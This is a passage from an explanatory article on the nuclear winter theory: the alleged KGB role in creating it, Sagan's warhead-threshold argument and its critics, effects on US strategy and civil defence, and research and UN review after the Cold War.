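Revkin found some support for several theories about Aleksandrov's disappearance but could not prove any of them. A scientist at NCAR suspected the Soviets, because Aleksandrov had begun to moderate his claims under pressure from American colleagues. Soviet newspapers accused the CIA, and in 1987 a senior KGB officer made the same accusation to the CIA's deputy director. Aleksandrov may instead have had a breakdown. His wife was seriously ill, a Pentagon report had just ridiculed his work, and the United States had barred him from its supercomputers. The physics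 of nuclear winter does not depend on what happened to him, because other groups had already run better models.

### Did the KGB invent the theory?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said the KGB was especially proud of having "created the myth of nuclear winter". In the version the journalist Matt Ridley retold in The Times, KGB head Yuri Andropov ordered a doomsday report to stir up protests against new American missiles in West Germany. Tretyakov said the KGB then spread the findings through peace groups and targeted the journal Ambio. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* treats the story as established and warns that in 2025 Russian propagandists were trying to revive fears of nuclear winter.

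The Soviet Union had a motive, and it promoted the theory from 1983 onwards. But Tretyakov had no part in the supposed operation. He relied on what colleagues had told him and on research at the KGB's training institute, and nobody has produced the documents.

The dates also count against Tretyakov's account. The CIA, which had good reason to expose such an operation, concluded in 1984 that Soviet research had begun only in 1983 and came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. Crutzen and Birks cited no Soviet climate research in their 1982 article, and Crutzen's interest in smoke went back to a forest fire he had seen in Colorado. Tretyakov also claimed that Kondratyev had produced a fraudulent, unpublished study of dust over the Karakum desert. Kondratyev's real work there was part of a joint programme with American scientists, who published it with him in 1976. By 1984 he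 was one of the Soviet critics of the nuclear winter theory.

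## What did nuclear winter change in strategy and policy?

Carl Sagan argued in Foreign Affairs that a country that launched a large surprise attack would ruin its own climate through nuclear winter, even if the enemy never fired back. He concluded that the superpowers should cut their arsenals by more than 90 percent. Officials in Washington took the science seriously enough to fund research, but concluded that their existing policy was sound.

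### Sagan's argument

Sagan reasoned in four steps:

1. A war fought with few enough warheads would have little effect on the climate, but beyond some threshold the damage would grow quickly. He put the threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.
2. A convincing first strike on the other side's nuclear forces would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400. Each also had several dozen bomber bases, submarine ports and command centres. An attacker would aim two or three warheads at each target.
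3. The attacker would therefore cross the threshold with its first blow. After perhaps ten days, the winds would bring the cold and darkness to its own territory.
4. As long as the world's arsenals exceeded the threshold, a computer fault or a reckless leader could cause a climatic catastrophe. The remedy was to reduce them until no war could.

By his count, the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

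### How firm was the threshold?

The threshold came from the TTAPS calculations, in which about 100 Tg of smoke was enough to cause severe cooling. Sagan acknowledged that the threshold number of warheads depended on their yields and targets, and thought a prudent government would assume a figure below his range.

Case 14, the TTAPS attack on cities alone, allows a rough check of Sagan's range. In that case, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons produced about 135 Tg of smoke, so 100 Tg would take about 740 warheads, well within his range. But Levi and Rothman had calculated that Case 14 assumed almost ten times as much smoke from city centres as the baseline case would have. On the baseline assumptions, 100 Tg would take about 7,000 such warheads. There were too few cities for that many, since Sagan counted fewer than 2,500 worldwide with more than 100,000 people. Both warhead totals would be lower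 with larger warheads, because each would burn more of a city.

Nuclear winter may also have no sharp threshold. In *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, the Livermore scientists expected mainly regional cooling from less than 50 Tg of smoke, and cold and darkness over much of both hemispheres from more than 300 Tg. Between those amounts, the result depended on the height of the smoke, the time of year and many other factors. In the TTAPS team's 1990 review, too, cooling increased gradually with the amount of smoke.

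Recent research has widened the range of estimates further. In the famine study by Xia and colleagues, 100 small warheads leave 255 million people without food, which would mean that serious harm begins far below Sagan's threshold of 500. If the Los Alamos group is right about the fires, the same war would hardly affect the climate. A gradual increase in harm with the number of warheads is still a good reason to have fewer, but it doesn't identify a number at which a government could safely stop making cuts.

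### Would a first strike have ruined the attacker?

Most of the targets in a first strike would have been missile silos, which would have produced little smoke. The Livermore scientists pointed out that TTAPS had assumed average forest cover around every military target, whereas most American missile fields lay among farms or prairie. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, told Congress that Small and Bush's estimate of the smoke from rural targets was lower than the TTAPS figure by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January.

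Explosions at ground level would also raise dust, for which Sagan gave a separate threshold of about 100 Tg of fine particles. At the rate in Case 11, 25,000 tons per megaton, reaching that threshold would take 4,000 megatons. A first strike with 4,500 warheads of 500 kilotons, the yield he called typical, totals 2,250 megatons and would raise about 56 Tg. It would exceed the threshold only with larger warheads or a dust rate closer to the much higher one in the "severe" cases.

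Sagan knew that many silos stood in open country, but he answered that other military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, were close enough to cities or forests for attacks on them to start great fires. This is true of many ports, airfields and headquarters. But his own first-strike scenario included only several dozen such targets on each side, and Levi and Rothman estimated that Case 14 required fires in about 1,000 cities. The argument also gave Moscow less reason for restraint than Washington, because a Soviet attack on silos in Montana and the Dakotas would probably have made less smoke than an American attack on the Soviet Union.

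An attacker could also strike in winter, when smoke would cool the land much less, though smoke that stayed in the atmosphere until the following summer would still do harm.

Retaliation would make a climatic disaster much more likely. If a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived the first strike, the victim could still send 500 warheads against cities. But the prospect of losing its cities already deterred each superpower. Nuclear winter gave an attacker another reason to fear retaliation, but only a weak reason to fear the climatic effects of a successful first strike.

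Nuclear winter could restrain only leaders who believed in it. Sagan compared the world's arsenals to a "Doomsday Machine", Herman Kahn's name for a device that would destroy everyone if war broke out. He noted that such a machine is useless if the enemy doesn't know about it. In December 1984 the CIA knew what Soviet leaders said publicly about nuclear winter, but not what they privately thought.

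### How few weapons would be safe?

Reducing 18,000 strategic warheads to 2,000 is a cut of 89 percent, and reducing them to 500 is a cut of 97 percent. The former diplomat George Kennan had already proposed halving the arsenals at once and eventually cutting them by more than 84 percent. Sagan sketched a schedule based on Kennan's proposal that would bring the world below the threshold by 2000. A rival plan called "build-down" would let each side modernise its missiles only if it gave up additional warheads, and Sagan calculated that it would not reach the threshold until about 2020.

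Sagan thought about 1,000 warheads would still deter an attack, since governments had publicly described arsenals of that size as an unmistakable deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s. But he saw that once each side had only a few hundred silos, an enemy could destroy almost all of them without crossing the climatic threshold. Deep cuts would therefore remove the danger to the attacker that was supposed to discourage a first strike. He proposed that both sides keep some weapons the other could not find or destroy, and even help each other do so.

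*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, raised two further problems. A government that relied on threatening cities would give up those targets last, so the potential smoke might fall by a much smaller proportion than the number of warheads. It might also build larger warheads to make up for having fewer. The review also raised the concern that deep cuts could weaken deterrence and encourage conventional wars that might become nuclear.

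Whether smaller arsenals would make the world safer is the hardest disagreement to settle. Fewer weapons would limit the damage from the worst possible war, but they might make some kind of war more likely. Climate models can help estimate the damage, but they can't show how a smaller arsenal would affect a government's decisions in a crisis.

### Other conclusions from the same science

If burning cities would cause nuclear winter, the superpowers could look for ways to fight without burning them. Sagan described warheads that would burrow into the ground before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres down digs a crater about 60 metres across, so a missile accurate to 35 metres could destroy a silo while starting few fires. Several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. But that would also make the warheads ideal for a first strike, and the victim could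 still retaliate with older weapons.

A treaty could instead forbid both sides to aim at cities. Inspectors could not enforce it, because a missile crew could change the target coordinates an hour after the inspectors left. Sagan saw some merit in a symbolic promise not to target cities. He was less impressed by a proposed ban on warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons, which would help protect the ozone layer but leave the danger from smoke.

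President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify missile defence, according to Scouras and colleagues. If defences stopped enough warheads, fewer cities would burn. Sagan replied that even optimists expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking warheads to get through. Five percent of 18,000 is 900, which is already within his threshold for nuclear winter. That reply depends on his threshold being right, but Sagan also argued that the Soviet Union would probably respond to an American defence by building more warheads.

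In 1985, the consulting firm Palomar gave the Pentagon a 73-page report on the policy implications of nuclear winter, which it had studied for a year. The Los Angeles Times obtained the report and described its findings in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Palomar suggested that missiles with one small warhead might be more useful than the new American MX, which carried ten large ones. It also doubted that threats of limited nuclear strikes would remain credible if even a limited war could endanger the United States.

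The theory could make war more dangerous. Palomar warned that an attacker worried about smoke might prefer to strike the enemy's leaders and command centres, because that would take far fewer warheads than destroying its missiles. With its leaders dead, the victim might be unable to stop the war. Sagan had described how local commanders might then go on firing for weeks.

Many officials thought the prospect of nuclear winter gave them no reason to change policy. John Ahearne of the research institute Resources for the Future explained why in a 1985 talk, later published in the institute's magazine, Resources. Most people in government who had thought about nuclear war already expected it to devastate several countries and gave preventing it as high a priority as they could.

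That position is consistent for anyone who expected a full exchange to destroy the country anyway. It is less convincing as a justification for plans for limited strikes or civil defence, which both assumed the country could survive. Palomar found that American planners did not consider how much smoke or dust each target would produce, so they could not tell whether a supposedly limited attack would stay below any threshold.

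### Shelters after 1983

Before nuclear winter, the case for shelters rested mainly on the first weeks, when fallout is most dangerous. The theory meant that survivors would also have to expect months of cold. Sagan noted that even the more ambitious civilian shelters held food and water for only a week or two. Most families could not afford a shelter that would keep them alive for a year, and those who could might come out to find no crops to eat. The ground might also freeze to a depth of about a metre, which would prevent people from digging improvised shelters with shovels and covering them with doors.

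Palomar told the Pentagon that evacuating the cities "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival". Survivors would need far more food, fuel and fresh water than the government planned for. The consultants thought that providing these supplies was not impossible and that preparation might greatly improve survivors' chances. A spokesman for FEMA, the agency responsible for civil defence, told the Los Angeles Times that it had not looked into the long-range implications.

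Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had long studied civil defence, examined the implications of nuclear winter for it. By the time of their conference paper *Nuclear Winter: The implications for civil defense*, three-dimensional models had reduced the expected cooling to 15 to 25°C after a summer war and a few degrees after a winter one. The researchers thought the loss of rain might be more serious than the cold. A later Oak Ridge report predicted that the Soviet Union would suffer more than the United States because it lay further north and its farms were less productive.

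Nuclear winter weakened the case for sending people into the countryside with two weeks' supplies and strengthened the case for storing food. SCOPE estimated that American grain stores could have fed the survivors for well over a year. Civil defence planners could reasonably have concluded that moving that grain deserved more attention than digging shelters.

### Countries outside the war

Ahearne thought nuclear winter mattered most to countries that had expected to stay out of the fighting. In Resources he compared them to spectators at a boxing match who discover that they may be hurt too. As an example, the geographer Gilbert White said at the same symposium that a single day of freezing temperatures could wipe out Japan's entire rice crop.

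Sagan wrote that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse without a bomb landing on its territory. American or Soviet shelters would not protect people in such countries. He thought the pressure these countries put on the nuclear powers "could be at least marginally significant".

New Zealand is the best example of a country that examined its own prospects. Its government banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from 1984 and made the ban law in 1987. The policy owed much more to anger over French nuclear tests in the Pacific and to a strong local peace movement than to climate models. But it left open what would happen to New Zealand if other countries fought a nuclear war.

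*New Zealand After Nuclear War*, a 1987 study by Wren Green, Tony Cairns and Judith Wright for the New Zealand Planning Council, concluded that the sudden end of trade threatened the country more than hunger, because it produced far more food than its people ate. New Zealand imported much of its fuel and most of its medicines, machinery and spare parts, and without them its farms, hospitals and transport would gradually fail. Keeping nuclear ships out of its harbours might make an attack less likely, but could not replace those imports. Countries with less food to spare, such as Japan, would have faced hunger as well as the loss of trade.

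### What the US government did

The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for studying the effects of nuclear weapons, had begun a research programme within months of the TTAPS paper. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, dates one of the agency's briefings, Peter Lunn's *Global Effects of Nuclear War*, to February 1984. The summary in the briefing slides lists "very large uncertainties" alongside a "serious potential for severe consequences". Lunn expected research to reduce the uncertainties but not to solve every problem.

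Lunn's budget for 1984 included $40,000 for Los Alamos to study how smoke would spread around the world, $70,000 for Palomar's work on policy and $200,000 for a contractor's study of the Soviet view. He planned to spend $1 million to $2 million the following year, with about 40 percent going to research on fires and their plumes and another 40 percent to the movement of smoke over regional distances and its effect on heat. Those priorities were sensible because the smoke was the weakest part of the 1983 calculation.

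In 1984, Congress passed a law requiring the defence secretary to review the research on nuclear winter, explain what it meant for nuclear strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence, and describe how he would use the results.

Weinberger delivered his report in March 1985. He accepted that smoke from a major nuclear war could cool at least the northern mid-latitudes, but wrote that nobody could predict by how much or for how long. In the preface, before reviewing any of the science, he concluded that the basic policy was still sound, as it had been after earlier discoveries of global effects. He argued that the United States had to prevent nuclear war by keeping a strong deterrent, while arms reductions and missile defence offered hope for the future.

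The report also rejected the idea that fear of a climatic disaster might deter the Soviet Union by itself. In a passage that Scouras and colleagues quote, it warned that the United States "cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope". This was a fair answer to anyone who wanted to rely on Soviet leaders believing a disputed theory, but it did not address Sagan's main concern that deterrence might fail through accident or miscalculation. Congress asked the Pentagon to redo the report in 1986.

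Federal research continued on a small scale. GAO, Congress's auditing office, counted about $3.6 million for nuclear winter studies in the 1986 fiscal year, equivalent to about a thousandth of one percent of the defence budget. Researchers compared their results at a three-day meeting in California in February 1986. The papers, collected in *Technical papers presented at the Defense Nuclear Agency Global Effects Review* (1986), cover the fuel in cities, the smoke from burning vegetation and other sources of uncertainty.

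Later that year, scientists from the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres (about 2.4 square kilometres) of the Angeles National Forest, near Los Angeles, and flew aircraft through the smoke. Science Musings (1986) describes how they measured the smoke's volume and how much sunlight it blocked. Because the fire burned wild vegetation, it could improve estimates for forests and scrub but provided little information about burning cities.

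By 1988 several federal agencies had jointly studied the consequences for food. The National Security Archive quotes their forecast of "severe disruption" to production, processing and distribution, which agreed with SCOPE's warning three years earlier. Government scientists had come to accept much of the concern about famine, but nobody has shown that this led the military to change its targets.

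### Did nuclear winter help to end the arms race?

Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive. In a New York Times interview in February 1985, he recalled the year without a summer and wondered what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could cause that. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader the following month, said in a 2000 interview that Soviet and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to all life on Earth, and that this knowledge had been "a great stimulus" to act.

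Gorbachev's statement is the best evidence that the theory influenced policy, because he made the decisions himself. But he made the statement more than a decade later, and politicians tend to remember their motives as simpler and nobler than they were. He had other strong reasons to seek agreements. The arms race was a heavy burden on a failing economy, he wanted better relations with the West, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had shown him how hard it was to handle even one nuclear disaster.

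Reagan took his main positions before the research on nuclear winter was published. In November 1981 he proposed that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which became the basis of the treaty he and Gorbachev signed in 1987. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The TTAPS results may have strengthened convictions he already held.

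The treaties show no sign of Sagan's threshold. The 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles but did not limit strategic arsenals. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, or 12,000 together, at least six times Sagan's upper figure. Later reductions went much further, but the United States and Russia still had more than 3,000 deployed strategic warheads between them in 2025.

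Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected the arms cuts. That seems right for the terms of the agreements, but the idea probably added to the general sense in Washington and Moscow that nobody could win a nuclear war.

### After the Cold War

Scouras and colleagues found that major studies of nuclear winter had essentially stopped by 1994, although nobody had disproved the theory. They attributed the decline mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the lack of a practical remedy, persistent scientific uncertainty and the mixture of science with politics. In the 1980s, a RAND paper on American and Soviet strategy had predicted that further research would probably bring both confirmations and contradictions without necessarily resolving the issue.

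American government agencies paid for most of the research in the 1980s. After research revived in 2007, much of the money came from new sources, including a Swiss government task force on disarmament, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. This funding kept the research going, but it also gave sceptics a reason to suspect the results. Scouras and colleagues observed that people's views of nuclear winter closely matched their views of nuclear weapons. They also worried that the field was so small that its members might be reviewing one another's papers.

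They recommended a government programme to settle the largest uncertainties about fires and smoke before anyone changed the arsenals or targets, because they thought deep cuts were unrealistic and small changes in targeting would achieve little. They acknowledged that governments can always use the need for more research as an excuse to do nothing. Some precautions they discussed, such as stores of food and seed, would also be useful after a volcanic eruption or a bad harvest, so there is less reason to wait for the research before taking them.

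Congress had already ordered the study that the National Academies published in 2025. A 2023 Academies study examined the models that the Defense Department uses to estimate the consequences of nuclear war, and found that they "focused on prompt effects and military objectives", as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Palomar had made much the same criticism of American planning 38 years earlier.

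The United Nations has begun a broader review. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war on the climate, health, farming and the world economy over periods from days to decades. The General Assembly approved the panel that December, with France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against. The UN appointed the members in July 2025, and their report, the first such UN study since 1988, is due in 2027.

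The panel was still at work in November 2026, when the Pugwash Conferences, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War*. The papers in this collection came from a workshop in Stockholm in June, where scientists, lawyers and policymakers discussed what a nuclear war would mean for the Nordic countries. Sweden and Finland stayed outside the Cold War alliances but have since joined NATO, so they now have to consider the possibility of a direct attack as well as the effects of other countries' wars.
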